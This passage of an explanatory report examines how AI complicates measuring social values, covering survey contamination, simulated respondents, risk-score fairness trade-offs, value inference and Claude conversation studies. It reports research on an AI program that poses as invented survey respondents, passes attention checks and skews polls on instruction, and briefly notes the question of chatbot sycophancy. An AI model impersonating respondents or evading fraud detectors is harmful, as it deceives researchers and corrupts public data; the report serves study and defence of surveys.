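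Wave 8 began in January 2024 in Canada and Thailand. A year later it was under way or about to start in 17 other places, including Brazil, Japan, Nigeria and the United States, while teams elsewhere were still raising money. The organisers aim to cover more than 80 countries. They originally scheduled the wave for 2024 to 2026, but Alexander says it will run until the end of 2028.

The two organisations agreed to collect data together in Europe in 2026 (European Values Study, 2023). European Values Study's *Survey 2026* records that the first country started fieldwork in December 2025, with others to follow through 2026. The Policy Institute at King's announced a £1 million grant for the British part in *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*. National teams get early access to the results, but by early May 2026 the World Values Survey had not announced a public release of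 wave 8 data on its news page.

When the data appear, comparing the two waves will show how professed values and trust changed as chatbots spread, but not how much of the change chatbots caused. Chatbots reached most countries at about the same time, after a pandemic and during high inflation, and no country remained without them for comparison. National teams can add up to 40 questions of their own. A question about how often people use AI would at least distinguish heavy users from others.

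The Dutch survey could take this further, because part of it follows the same individuals. *World Value Survey* (Boukes) describes a panel with interviews in 2012, 2020 and 2026, whereas most countries draw new people every time. If the 2026 interviews record AI use, researchers can check whether heavy users' values were already diverging from other people's between 2012 and 2020, before the chatbots came. A gap that opened only afterwards would suggest that AI use contributed, but would not prove it, since these people chose whether to use AI, and whatever led them to it may also have changed their values.

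## Can values still be surveyed once AI can answer the questions?

Researchers can still survey values, but they now have to establish who or what produced the answers. A program can pose as a respondent and collect the fee. A real respondent can let an LLM write the answers. A researcher can also skip the respondents and use an LLM to simulate their answers. People often group all three as AI contamination, but the remedies differ, and simulating respondents deceives nobody if the researcher discloses it.

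### Programs that pose as respondents

Most of the worry is about *opt-in* surveys, in which anyone can sign up online and answer questions for a small payment. Survey platforms try to screen out careless people with attention checks, such as an instruction to tick "disagree" on the next line. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program that answers surveys in the role of an invented person. In tests, it passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 attention checks, and it could skew a poll's results when told to. Westwood concluded that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent answer came from a human.

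His experiment shows what such a program can do, but he wrote that nobody had a precise measure of how many are in use. Andrew Gordon, a researcher at the survey platform Prolific, and his colleagues tried to measure this in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026). They recruited 5,200 respondents in 13 samples from 10 platforms and ran a detector on every response. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the detector flagged fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses in 12 of the samples, and about 16 per cent of the 400 from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs.

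Even those 16 per cent were probably not chatbots. The flagged answers were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, but when the team gave chatbots the same survey, they did better than people on nearly every measure. Gordon thinks the flagged answers came from simple scripted bots, which have been a problem in online surveys for decades.

Prolific paid for this study, built the detector and sells access to respondents. In an open letter, *The AI agent debate in online research*, the company's chief executive, Bradley (2026), cites the results and promises customers twice the cost of any response that turns out to come from an AI agent. Westwood, who declined to collaborate on the study, told Retraction Watch that Prolific has a financial stake in the outcome and that outsiders cannot check its claims because the company has not given them access to the detector. Gordon replies that the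 detector caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. But only five AI systems produced those 125 surveys, so the test is weak evidence of how well the detector would catch a system built to evade it.

Westwood's own evidence has a similar weakness. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in *Reply to Westwood* that he withheld his code, so nobody can reproduce his figures. The secrecy is understandable, since publishing the code or the detector could help fraudsters, but it leaves readers unable to check either side's results. They also argue that Westwood failed to distinguish between people who get help from an LLM, programs that complete a survey when somebody gives them the link, and programs that operate on a survey platform unaided. A program of the last kind would have to open an account, build up a credible history and avoid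 suspicion over many surveys, which Westwood did not test. The journal that had published Westwood's paper rejected the reply in May 2026. Gordon co-wrote the reply, and Rothschild has advised Prolific.

Another preprint, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, reports much higher rates. Across seven platforms, between 6 and 41 per cent of respondents failed its tests for AI, compared with 2.4 per cent of people tested in person. The two studies used different tests, and it isn't clear which is more accurate. Both found enormous differences between platforms, so a single rate for online surveys would be of little use.

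### People who let a chatbot write their answers

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, studied real respondents who get help from AI. They gave 250 people a survey about drones and privacy, with about 50 people in each of five versions. The Prolific versions were a five-minute survey, a ten-minute survey, and one with a request not to use AI. The Mechanical Turk versions were the five-minute survey and one that blocked copying and pasting.

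In Xu and Malkin's study, the share of respondents who seemed to have used an LLM for at least one written answer ranged from under 10 per cent on Prolific to over 80 per cent on Mechanical Turk. When asked not to use one, nobody on Prolific seemed to, but under 10 per cent of 50 people is at most four, so the fall to zero could be chance. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk made the answers worse. Xu and Malkin had no independent record of who had used an LLM, and they could not distinguish respondents who had it tidy their grammar from those who had it invent an opinion.

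Zhang, Xu and Alvero, in earlier work that Xu and Malkin cite, found that LLM answers were less varied and more positive than people's, which could distort a study of values. Of their online respondents, 34 per cent admitted using an LLM. The Stanford Graduate School of Business gives the example of a workplace survey about diversity. If staff let AI write their comments, the employer may read kind remarks about every group and conclude that discrimination is not a problem. However, the finding of uniformity comes from answers that researchers generated with LLMs, so it does not show how much real respondents' answers have converged.

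Surveys of values consist mostly of questions with fixed answers, such as a rating from 1 to 10, which few people need a chatbot to answer. LLM help mainly damages the evidence about people's reasons, because respondents who hold the same value for different reasons may all submit the same LLM's explanation.

### How much contamination hides a decline?

Suppose a survey asks people to rate from 1 to 10 how important it is to be honest with strangers. Before chatbots, the average was 6.00. Some years later the true average has fallen to 5.85, but 16 per cent of the answers now come from AI, and these average 7.0. The survey's result is then

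0.84 × 5.85 + 0.16 × 7.0 = 6.03.

The decline has disappeared, and honesty even seems to have gained a little. The table shows what happens under other assumptions.

| False answers in the later survey | Average reported | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.85 | −0.15 |
| 1%, averaging 7.0 | 5.86 | −0.14 |
| 13%, averaging 7.0 | 6.00 | 0.00 |
| 16%, averaging 7.0 | 6.03 | +0.03 |
| 16%, averaging 5.5 | 5.79 | −0.21 |

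False answers shift the survey average by their share of all answers multiplied by the gap between their average and the human average. Here the gap is 1.15 points, so a share of 13 per cent is enough to cancel a fall of 0.15 points. If the share is 1 per cent, a large survey can still detect the fall. With 4,000 people in each wave and a standard deviation of 2, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than 0.09 points between waves.

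AI answers would plausibly be too favourable to honesty. Westwood found that his program never endorsed two statements on a scale measuring a wish for chaos, and he suspected that its safety training was partly responsible. But if Gordon is right about Mechanical Turk, the false answers there come from crude scripts. A script that clicks at random on a scale from 1 to 10 averages 5.5, which would exaggerate the decline, as the last row shows. So even the direction of the error depends on what the flagged responses are.

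Contamination distorts a trend much less when its level stays constant. If AI had supplied 16 per cent of the answers in both waves, the averages would have been 6.16 and 6.03, and most of the fall would still show. The risk of distortion is greatest when researchers compare an opt-in survey from before 2022 with one from today.

A researcher who knew the share of AI answers and their average could subtract their effect from the results. In practice she would have only a range for the share, such as the 11 to 16 per cent estimated for Mechanical Turk. In this example, that range would put the human average between 5.85 and 5.91, even if she knew that the AI answers averaged 7.0.

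AI answers can also change the spread of the results. If people's ratings have a standard deviation of 2 and the AI ratings have one of 0.5, the 16 per cent of ratings that come from AI would reduce the overall standard deviation to 1.89. A researcher could mistake this for people's views becoming more alike, even if the people surveyed disagreed as much as before.

### Researchers who simulate their respondents

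A simulated survey avoids fraudulent respondents because AI answers in place of people. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) introduces a thorough test of the idea by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) explains that the researchers used three surveys of randomly selected American adults from January to April 2026 and made a "digital twin" of each person they included, 6,700 of them for the largest survey. Each twin was an LLM given one person's age, income, religious attendance, voting record and other details, along with 71 answers that the person had given in 2025, including one on whether most people can be trusted. The twin then took the survey one question at a time.

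This test favoured the LLM, which already had a good deal of information about each person's outlook, but its answers were still off by 12 percentage points on average. The most telling result in Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026) was for President Trump's approval rating. Among real Americans it fell from 37 per cent in January to 34 per cent in April, but among the twins it was 46 per cent both times. The twins closely matched Democrats but missed the growing disappointment among Republicans, whose approval they put at 88 per cent in April when it was 69 per cent.

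A person's 2025 answers can't show that they changed their mind in 2026, and an LLM's training data also ends at some date. A simulation can therefore extend old patterns, but people repeat surveys of values to find out whether those patterns still hold. A long record of past polling did not help either. Pew had asked more than 120 of its survey questions before, and the average error on these was also 12 points.

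The twins' answers also varied too little. According to Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026), 47 per cent of the questions had at least one answer that no twin chose, which never happened with the human respondents. No twin chose "very well" when asked how well "honest" described the president, while between a tenth and a quarter of real Americans chose "very well" for descriptions of this kind. The twins also tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups, according to Smith's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026). A researcher using them to study tolerance could easily miss the intolerant minority, or report two hostile camps where the real differences are milder.

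Other tests have gone somewhat better. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns report simulated results within 2.1 points of a real poll on Trump's approval, but off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less familiar questions. Raising the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 only reduced the average error from 6.8 to 6.7 points, because a larger sample reduces chance error but doesn't correct a mistaken picture of the public. The report comes from Verasight, a polling company with an interest in the answer, though its results are broadly in line with Pew's.

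Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, asked an LLM what percentage of a group would choose each answer, instead of having it role-play members of the group one at a time. The percentages were closer to the real distribution than the role-played answers in 77 per cent of 1,680 combinations of question and group, and the spread of answers was much more realistic. But the real survey dated from 2022, and its data were public before the LLM's training ended, so the LLM's estimates may partly reflect survey results in its training data.

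Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, ruled this out by registering their predictions before anyone had answered. They simulated 1,271 residents of the Baltimore area and predicted the answers to 22 new questions. The simulation ranked the questions well by their average answer (a correlation of 0.71, where 1 is perfect), but poorly by how much people disagreed (0.31). Some individual predictions were far off, such as that 64 per cent of residents had opened a window in the past day, when 37.5 per cent had. Bafna and colleagues therefore recommend using simulation to choose which questions to ask, and then putting those questions to people. The polling company Gallup takes much the same position and says it will never present simulated responses as human ones.

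### People whose judgement AI has already shaped

Suppose researchers solve all these problems. An interviewer asks a woman in person how wrong it is to mislead a buyer, and she answers sincerely, without consulting AI. But she has taken her moral dilemmas to a chatbot for three years, and those conversations shaped most of what she now thinks about honesty in business. Her answer accurately records her current view, but researchers cannot tell from it what she would have thought without AI.

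Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, make this argument about the data on which developers train LLMs. Developers can keep old data, filter out machine-written text or pay people to write new material. These measures keep the data clean but, in their words, "cannot restore the independence of the behaviour that produces it". Each assumes that there are still people whose judgement AI has not touched, and whom one could go and ask. The same assumption lies behind any attempt to measure AI's effect on values by finding an unaffected sample. (If new models learn from people whom older models have influenced, the effect may also feed on itself.)

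How much AI's influence on respondents matters depends on what the survey is for. A researcher who wants to know what people value today can use an answer that AI helped shape, as long as it is the respondent's own view. People have always formed their values with the help of priests, newspapers and friends, and researchers don't discard their answers for that reason. Measuring how much AI has changed people's values is harder, because it requires a comparison with people whose values AI has not changed.

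A lottery like the one in the car dealerships would still be informative. But if both groups already use chatbots at home, it would measure the effect of giving one more AI system to people who already use several, not the effect of the first.

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno concede that nobody knows how widely people delegate decisions to AI. Most of the studies they draw on show only that people consult AI or would be willing to, not that they follow its advice with little thought. The baseline untouched by AI may be disappearing, but there is no good evidence yet that it has gone.

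### What researchers can do

Face-to-face interviews with randomly chosen people, such as those the World Values Survey conducted in South Africa, keep out programs posing as respondents and make it awkward to consult a chatbot, but they are expensive. Gordon told Retraction Watch that going back to in-person interviews alone would be "extremely regressive", because their samples are usually less diverse. That objection is fair for laboratory experiments on students, but not for a national survey that draws adults from every province. A bigger problem is that people may give more respectable answers to an interviewer than to a screen. If a country switches from online to face-to-face interviews between waves, the change of method could look like a rise in honesty, so researchers should run both side by side at least once.

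A cheaper alternative is an online panel open only to people who are randomly selected and invited, so a fraudster cannot sign up a hundred times. Westwood wants researchers to verify that participants are human, and says in Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) that the technology to do this exists. Checking identities would stop invented people from registering, though a verified person can still paste in a chatbot's answer.

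Screening out suspicious responses after a survey helps less than one might hope. Mercer (2026) tested three screening methods in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*. One of them, matching respondents against voter records, increased the error because it removed valid cases.

Surveys from before chatbots are the only direct record of what people said they valued at the time, so they are worth preserving with their exact wording and sampling methods. They don't cover questions that nobody thought to ask then. Pew's results give little reason to trust an LLM's guesses about how people surveyed in 2019 would have answered such questions, and people in later decades might mistake those guesses for evidence.

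Finally, researchers can ask respondents whether they used AI to answer the survey and what part it plays in their decisions. Honest respondents will say if they used AI for the survey, and researchers can then check whether the results change without them. For decisions, asking how often people use AI is too crude, because someone who asks a chatbot for recipes every day may never have asked it about right and wrong. It would be better to ask about the last time they had to decide whether to tell someone an unwelcome truth, including whether they consulted an AI system, whether they asked anyone else, and whether they did what the AI suggested. Researchers need to start asking this while many people still make such decisions without AI.

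## What do AI-assisted decisions reveal about a society's values?

Surveys record what people say they value, and chatbots have made those answers harder to trust. But AI systems also record decisions, which are a different kind of evidence. A lender that scores loan applications has to set a minimum score for approval, which forces somebody to choose between aims that people usually endorse together. A travel app stores which of two trains each customer picked, and thousands of such choices may show how people rank their values.

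### The trade-off inside a risk score

Suppose the car dealer's finance partner scores loan applications for the risk that they contain false statements, and refuses any that the system flags as high-risk. Nearly everyone would agree that it should treat applicants from different towns fairly. Four quantities describe how it treats a town:

- **Base rate (p):** the share of applications that contain a false statement.
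- **Positive predictive value (PPV):** the share of flagged applications that really contain one.
- **True positive rate (TPR):** the share of applications with a false statement that the system flags.
- **False positive rate (FPR):** the share of honest applications that it flags.

Any three of these determine the fourth. Out of N applications, pN contain a false statement, and the system flags TPR × pN of those. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − p)N honest applications gives

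FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

Suppose that PPV and TPR are both 0.7 in both towns, but that half of the applications from Ashton and a fifth of those from Burley contain a false statement. The false positive rate is 1 × 0.3/0.7 × 0.7 = 30 per cent in Ashton and 0.25 × 0.3/0.7 × 0.7 = 7.5 per cent in Burley. An honest person in Ashton is four times as likely to be refused as one in Burley, although a flag is equally reliable in both towns.

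Each cell of the table gives the percentage of flags that are correct, the percentage of false statements that are caught and the percentage of honest applicants who are flagged. The lender can make the last of these, the false positive rate, equal, but then at least one of the other two has to differ.

| What differs between the towns | Ashton | Burley |
|---|---|---|
| The risk to honest applicants | 70 / 70 / 30 | 70 / 70 / 7.5 |
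| The share of false statements caught | 70 / 17.5 / 7.5 | 70 / 70 / 7.5 |
| The reliability of a flag | 70 / 70 / 30 | 37 / 70 / 30 |

In the second row, the lender misses more than four in five of Ashton's false statements. In the third, it wrongly refuses 240 of every 1,000 applicants from Burley, up from 60. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the system makes no mistakes.

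A loan officer who went by instinct would face the same conflict, because the identity holds for any way of sorting people into two groups. But she would probably never notice it, since nobody would have counted her mistakes by town. A scoring system makes mistakes easy to count by town, and somebody then has to decide which inequality to accept.

### The COMPAS dispute

American courts had this argument over COMPAS, a system sold by Northpointe that scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica examined its scores in Broward County, Florida. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. Among those who did reoffend, black defendants were about half as likely to have been rated low-risk. Northpointe replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate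 for both groups, and other researchers showed that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate.

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) used the identity to show that both sides' figures could be right. In data on 6,150 defendants, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended, so equally accurate ratings had to produce unequal error rates. Among white defendants rated high-risk, about 59 per cent reoffended. To match that percentage for black defendants while lowering their false positive rate to the white level, COMPAS would have had to miss around 70 per cent of the black defendants who reoffended.

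The trade-off is less severe if the accuracy of the rating can differ slightly between the groups. Chouldechova found that allowing this made a much wider range of error rates possible, and she thinks it may sometimes be the best choice. One way to do it is to use a different cutoff for each group.

The dispute showed that people used "fairness" for two different standards. Northpointe's defenders wanted a rating to mean the same for everyone, while its critics wanted everyone who would not reoffend to have the same risk of a bad rating. Someone can hold both standards without ever having to rank them. The surveys Mann reviewed show a similar gap between agreement on abstract values and agreement on concrete cases.

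A cutoff also implies how bad one kind of mistake is considered relative to the other. Suppose a court detains everyone whose risk of reoffending is above t, to do as little harm as possible. At the cutoff, the expected harms of detaining and releasing are equal, so releasing someone who reoffends must count as (1 − t)/t times as bad as detaining someone who would not have. Chouldechova cites estimates of this ratio from 2.6 to more than 15, which correspond to cutoffs from about 28 per cent to about 6 per cent or lower. The old legal maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer implies a cutoff of 91 per cent.

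A number built into a decision tool reveals the values of whoever chose it. COMPAS, which some American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend, is evidence of what the developer Northpointe and its customers were prepared to accept. Most Americans had no say in it. To learn what the public values, researchers would have to show people the options and their consequences and ask them to choose.

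The base rates may also be misleading, because the data include only the offences that came to official attention. According to FBI figures quoted by Chouldechova, the police cleared 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes. If the police catch black offenders more often than white ones, part of the difference between 51 and 39 per cent comes from policing.

### Inferring values from train journeys

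Researchers can also look for trade-offs in choices that people have already made. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, did this with 388 Swiss rail travellers. Each traveller had stated a preference between two routes nine times, given the travel time, the price, the number of changes and the interval between trains. The researchers assumed that three values guided these choices: saving time, saving money and comfort. Nobody thinks less of a neighbour for taking the slow train, so these are hardly moral standards, but the same method could be applied to honesty or fairness. It has five steps:

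1. **Define the values.** For each value, a small neural network learns to score routes from pairs in which one route serves that value better.
2. **Describe a value system by weights.** The weights on the three values add up to 1, and a route's total score is the weighted sum of its scores.
3. **Turn scores into choices.** The model treats choices as noisy. If one route scores a point higher than the other, it expects people to choose that route 73 per cent of the time.
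4. **Sort people into groups.** The algorithm assigns each traveller to the value system that best matches their choices, adjusts the weights to suit each group, and repeats. Now and then it adds or removes a group at random, in case a better arrangement exists.
5. **Decide how many groups to keep.** More groups match the choices better, but their value systems become harder to tell apart. The researchers divide the disagreement between the two most similar value systems by the share of choices that the model gets wrong, and a high ratio is good.

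A single value system, with almost all its weight on comfort, matched 80.7 per cent of the choices. The ratio in the last step was highest with two groups, but two groups matched only 81.5 per cent, so the researchers preferred three, which matched 84.5 per cent.

| Group | Travellers (average) | Weight on time / money / comfort | Choices matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | 0.02 / 0.05 / 0.92 | 86.5% |
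| Time | 88 | 0.70 / 0.04 / 0.26 | 79.7% |
| Money | 38 | 0.05 / 0.89 / 0.06 | 81.6% |

These groups fit information that was not given to the algorithm, which is the best sign that they are real. In the time group, 23 per cent were travelling on business, compared with 9 per cent of all travellers. In the money group, 16 per cent were going shopping, twice the overall share. But this also suggests that the groups may reflect the purpose of the journey rather than lasting values. The same woman may choose a faster, more expensive train on Monday, when her employer buys the ticket, and look for the cheapest one on Saturday. The study recorded only one kind of trip for each person, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

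The shared meanings are also a limited discovery, because the researchers supplied them. They defined the more comfortable route as the one with fewer changes and a shorter interval between trains, and the network reproduced this definition perfectly. This shows that the network can learn a definition of comfort, but not that travellers share one. In 28 per cent of cases, one route had fewer changes but the other had a shorter interval, so the network was free to rank either as more comfortable. The researchers suspect that this freedom is why the single value system gave all its weight to comfort.

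The weights depend heavily on these definitions. When Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues enforced the definitions less strictly, the weights of the single value system changed to 0.15 for time, 0.35 for money and 0.50 for comfort. This value system matched 89.5 per cent of choices, while a model that included no values matched 96.4 per cent. The travellers' choices evidently followed a more complicated pattern than three weights can express.

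An example adapted from the paper's supplement shows why it isn't enough to know how people rank options on each value. Suppose an express train is the fastest and most expensive, a slow train is the cheapest, and a third train is in between on both speed and price. A traveller likes the express best, then the slow train, then the third. If the trains' scores for speed and cheapness are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.3, 0.3), weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give totals of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, which match her preferences. If the third train's cheapness score rises to 0.7, it is still between the other two. But preferring the slow train to the third now requires more weight on cheapness than on speed, while preferring the express to the slow train requires the opposite, so no weights fit her preferences even though the trains' rankings on speed and cheapness haven't changed.

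*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, extended the method to sequences of actions and tested it on simulated people whose true value systems the researchers knew. For 15 simulated firefighters with five value systems between them, the algorithm found four or five groups and matched 97 per cent of preferences. The study also simulated 28 drivers, who weighed speed of arrival, safety and comfort in 14 different ways. The algorithm matched 91 per cent of their preferences but sorted them into only four to six groups. A small minority in a real society could be absorbed into a larger group in the same way, and the overall match would still look good.

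### Values without a common scale

In a weighted sum, enough of one value can make up for any loss of another. This is reasonable for choosing between train journeys, but it can't describe a car dealer who would not hide a car's past accident for any amount of money. Unless honesty gets all the weight, the sum implies that a large enough profit would change her mind.

In *Culture in the Code*, Schmer-Galunder (2026) uses anthropology to object more broadly that nobody can infer values from behaviour and put them on one scale without distorting them. Some goods have no substitute. For example, in some cultures a place is part of a person's identity through kinship, memories and obligations, so no equally useful territory could replace it.

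An act may also have a meaning that an outsider cannot see. At the Balinese cockfights the anthropologist Clifford Geertz described, two owners would bet at even odds when one bird was visibly outmatched, and a man might stake a large part of his annual income. The men were betting to show loyalty and save face, but someone who saw only the bets would conclude that they loved risk or couldn't judge a bird.

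Timing can matter too. In Marcel Mauss's classic study of gifts, a person who returns a gift immediately turns it into a transaction, so the delay is part of what makes it reciprocity. A system that measured reciprocity by how quickly people repaid each other would give its highest scores to those who had missed the point. (A measure like this can also come to replace the value it stands for, which is a separate problem.)

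Better mathematics can address part of this objection. A model can give some values absolute priority, and the follow-up study proposes research on value systems that are not weighted sums and that change with context. Institutions also can't avoid trade-offs by declaring values incomparable, since a court that uses risk scores still has to set a cutoff. But an outsider can't learn what a bet on a losing bird means from a formula. Somebody has to ask the people involved or live among them, and Schmer-Galunder concedes that anthropological fieldwork, which takes one to three years, is impractical for this purpose. She relies on ethnographic examples and did not test how often systems that infer values make such mistakes.

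### The same choices fit opposite values

An outsider at the cockfight has to decide whether a strange bet is a mistake or the expression of a value he hasn't thought of. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can never settle such a question. They divide a person into a *reward function*, which rates every action in every situation, and a *planner*, which turns those ratings into conduct. An observer sees only the conduct, and for any reward function at all there is some planner that would produce it. Take a dealer who always mentions accidents:

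- She values honesty and acts on her values.
- She values deceit and always does the opposite of what she values.
- She values nothing and mentions accidents out of habit.

All three explanations predict the same conduct in every sale she could ever make, so watching her for longer won't help.

The paper's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't favour the sensible one over the last two, however far-fetched they seem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Reversing both the dealer's values and the way she acts on them adds very little to the program, so the deceitful dealer is about as simple as the honest one. The dealer with no values is probably simpler than any realistic account, which would have to include all her biases. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of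 people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to specify by how much, and why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The claim that the dealer with no values is simpler than a realistic account is a conjecture, though a plausible one.

People infer each other's values all the time, and often agree about them. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, they can do this because they share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. The train study relied on the assumption that travellers' mistakes are random and become rarer as the difference between two routes grows. That assumption fails when mistakes are systematic. For example, a traveller who always takes the first train on the list will seem to value whatever the trains listed first have in common.

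Milder cases matter more in practice, because no one seriously suspects the honest dealer of secretly loving deceit. The accounts of a plumber who takes untaxed cash look the same whether he doesn't care about honesty or cares but gives in to temptation. If he says he's ashamed, that is evidence of weakness rather than indifference only if we assume that people know and report their own values. This is also a normative assumption, and a doubtful one, because people's assessments of their values can change with the order of the questions.

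### When people follow the recommendation

When people delegate decisions to AI, it becomes even harder to infer their values from what they do. Suppose an AI system advises people selling their cars privately to mention a past accident in the first line of the advertisement rather than at the end, which would also be honest but less helpful to buyers. If 70 per cent of sellers accept any recommendation and the other 30 per cent decide for themselves and split evenly, 85 per cent (70 + 15) will mention the accident in the first line. An observer could mistake this for a broad consensus on openness, even though the sellers who thought about it were evenly divided.

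Randomising the recommendation lets us separate its influence from the sellers' own preferences. The system recommends the first line to a random half of the sellers, and 85 per cent of them put the accident there. It recommends the end to the other half, and 15 per cent of them put the accident in the first line. The difference of 70 points is the share of sellers who follow whichever recommendation they get. The 15 per cent who chose the first line against the advice are half of the remaining 30 per cent, so we also recover the even split among sellers who decide for themselves.

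The next table compares three societies that look identical as long as the system always recommends the first line.

| Accept any recommendation | Favour the first line, among the rest | Choose it when the system recommends it | Choose it when the system recommends the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 85% | 15% |
| 50% | 70% | 85% | 35% |
| 0% | 85% | 85% | 85% |

Only the last of the three societies has a consensus, though all three appear to have one. An algorithm like the one in the train study would probably find one dominant value system in each of them if its data came from a system that always recommends the same thing.

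To show what the sellers who accept any recommendation would have chosen on their own, the experiment needs another group that gets no advice. If 60 per cent of that group choose the first line, 15 points come from people who decide for themselves and the other 45 from people who would have accepted any recommendation. This means that about 64 per cent of the sellers who accept any recommendation would have chosen the first line without advice. The calculation assumes that nobody does the opposite of what the system recommends. If some people do, the difference between the two halves understates how many accept any recommendation.

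Researchers can ethically randomise advice only when every option is acceptable. A company can randomly recommend one of two honest advertisements, but it can't tell half of its customers to conceal an accident. Researchers therefore can't use randomisation to study many of the decisions in which honesty is most at stake.

### What a chatbot's values show about its users

Conversations with chatbots contain people's reasons and wishes as well as their choices, and companies hold enormous numbers of them. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied a random sample of 700,000 conversations with Claude, their employer Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in February 2025. They kept the 308,210 in which Claude's reply depended on more than facts. To protect users' privacy, they had Claude read the conversations and label the values that users and Claude expressed.

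Claude identified 3,307 different values in its own replies and 2,483 in what users wrote. The most common in its replies were helpfulness (23.4 per cent of conversations), professionalism (22.9), transparency (17.4), clarity (16.6) and thoroughness (14.3). Users' values were much more varied, and the most common were authenticity (3.8 per cent), efficiency (2.6) and clarity (2.2). Neither top ten includes honesty, fairness, reciprocity or tolerance, though transparency is close in meaning to honesty.

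Huang and colleagues defined a value as any consideration about what is good or right that seemed to influence a reply. This definition covers much more than the lasting standards by which people judge conduct. Conversations labelled "authenticity" were most often about marketing, fiction and job applications. A user who wants an advertisement to sound authentic is asking for a style, and may not care whether the advertisement is true.

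The two lists were also compiled under different rules, since Claude's values could be implicit in a reply but a user's value counted only if the user stated it. Even under this stricter rule, the counts of user values are uncertain. One round of labelling found user values in 45 per cent of conversations, while a separate round, which classified how Claude responded to those values, found them in 64 per cent. Human reviewers judged 98.8 per cent of the extracted values they checked to be accurate, but Claude may still be inclined to see helpfulness in its own replies.

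Anthropic trains Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless, and many of the values in its replies fit those aims, so they shouldn't be read as a summary of its users' values. Some of the others may come from the user. When Claude supported a user's values, Claude and the user expressed the same value in 20.1 per cent of cases, compared with 1.2 per cent when Claude strongly resisted them. The labels don't record who brought up a value first, and Huang and colleagues leave open whether the overlap is appropriate responsiveness or sycophancy, the tendency to approve of whatever a user says.

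The values in an AI's reply are sometimes the opposite of the user's. Claude strongly resisted users' values in 3.0 per cent of conversations, typically when users wanted harmful or unethical content. When users valued deception, its replies tended to express honesty and ethical integrity. Honesty could therefore become more common in Claude's replies because more people had asked it to help them deceive someone. Claude's users are also not a random sample of any society, and most come with a task to finish, so they have little reason to mention what they care about most. Researchers who want to know that would have to ask them, and could use a chatbot to conduct the interviews.

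## Can AI help people find the values they share?

A chatbot has interviewed 500 Americans about their values, and another AI system has drafted joint statements for British residents who disagreed about politics. Participants mostly accepted the results in both cases, but it is harder to tell whether the systems found values people already shared or led them to accept new ones.

### From an interview to a moral graph

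*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) introduced *Moral Graph Elicitation*, a method intended to provide a better target for training AI systems. It was part of a wider effort to align AI and institutions with what people value. When researchers ask the public for principles, they get statements such as that AI "should always do the right thing", which are easy to support but too vague to apply.

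Klingefjord and colleagues define a value by what a person pays attention to when choosing, provided they consider this part of living well and not just a means to an end. Someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough to talk. Only the second check reflects her values. On this definition, one word can cover several values. The paper splits honesty into three: not claiming more than the evidence supports, choosing words that the listener won't misunderstand, and saying what feels true even when it is risky.

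The method has five steps:

1. **Interview.** A participant picks a hard question that someone might ask a chatbot, and says what the chatbot should consider in its reply. An LLM then asks about choices the participant has made, or about people they admire. If they answer with a slogan or a rule, it asks what good the rule protects.
2. **Card.** The LLM writes a card with a title and a short list of things to pay attention to. The participant can ask for changes.
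3. **Merging.** If the new card closely matches an existing one, the participant sees the existing card instead and says how well it fits.
4. **Comparison.** The LLM writes stories in which somebody moves from one value to another, and participants judge whether that person became wiser. A wiser value makes clear what really mattered about the old one, or balances it with other things that matter.
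5. **Graph.** If a majority sees a gain in wisdom in a given context, an arrow leads from the first card to the second. An algorithm then ranks the cards.

### Three values worked by hand

Suppose the hard question comes from a car dealer who wants to know whether to mention an accident after a perfect repair. The interviews produce three cards:

- **Legal duty:** mention what the law requires.
- **Frankness:** mention everything you know about the car.
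- **Informed choice:** mention whatever could change this buyer's mind, in words the buyer will understand.

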